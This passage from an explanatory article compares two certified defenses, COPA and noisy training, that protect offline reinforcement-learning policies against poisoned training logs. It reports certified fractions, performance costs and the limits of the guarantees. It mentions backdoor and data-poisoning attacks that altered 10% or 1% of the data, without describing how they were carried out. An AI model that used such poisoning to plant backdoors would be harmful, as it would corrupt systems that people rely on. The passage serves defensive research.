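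The certificates rely on 50 trained policies per task and an estimate of J from 500 episodes, so they hold with high probability instead of certainty. For games with a few possible actions, the method also certifies individual choices, using the share of policies that prefer each action. The reward certificate works in random environments and with continuous actions, which *COPA* cannot handle.

The noise lowers performance on clean data. In Freeway, DQN's average reward fell from 20.1 without noise to 16.0 with the most noise tested. In Breakout, the average reward of C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, fell from 389.3 to 102.7. IQL's return on HalfCheetah fell only from 96.5 to 83.4.

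### Comparing the two certificates

Liu and colleagues report the largest share of trajectories that an attacker could change while each method still guaranteed a loss below 50%. They tested their method on the two games with DQN and C51, while *COPA* used both of these and QR-DQN, another relative of DQN. The approximate counts below follow from the sizes of the logs:

| Game | *COPA* | Noisy training |
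|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.008% (10 of 121,892) | 7.17% (70 of 976) |
| Breakout | 0.0075% (16 of 209,049) | 2.05% (75 of 3,648) |

In Freeway, the certified share is about 900 times larger, but the number of trajectories is only seven times larger. Most of the difference in shares arises because the 2025 tests used much smaller logs. The guarantees also differ, because *COPA* bounds the reward of one short, deterministic episode, while noisy training bounds the average return.

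Liu and colleagues' tests of individual actions give a fairer comparison because they used the same setting for both methods and noise levels that gave similar rewards. With DQN in Freeway, noisy training withstood changes to 58.7 trajectories on average, compared with 10.1 for *COPA*. Its advantage was much smaller in Breakout, where the figures were 7.6 and 6.6.

### Attacks outside the certificates

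Both certificates are too small to cover several of the attacks described earlier. Gong and colleagues replaced 10% of the records to plant their backdoors, more than either method allows. Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of the data, and those changes could be spread over many trajectories. Liu and colleagues can also certify against changes to individual records, and their method withstands about ten times as many altered records as altered trajectories. In Freeway, that would be roughly 700 of 2 million records, or 0.035%.

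The certificates cover changes to the log but not to the training program. They hold only if the policy receives accurate observations in deployment, so they do not cover faulty sensors or altered camera images. An action certificate applies only to the state for which it was calculated, and it does not guarantee that the action is good. If the clean log contains no examples of a car braking for pedestrians, all 50 policies may agree to keep driving, and the vote will certify that action.
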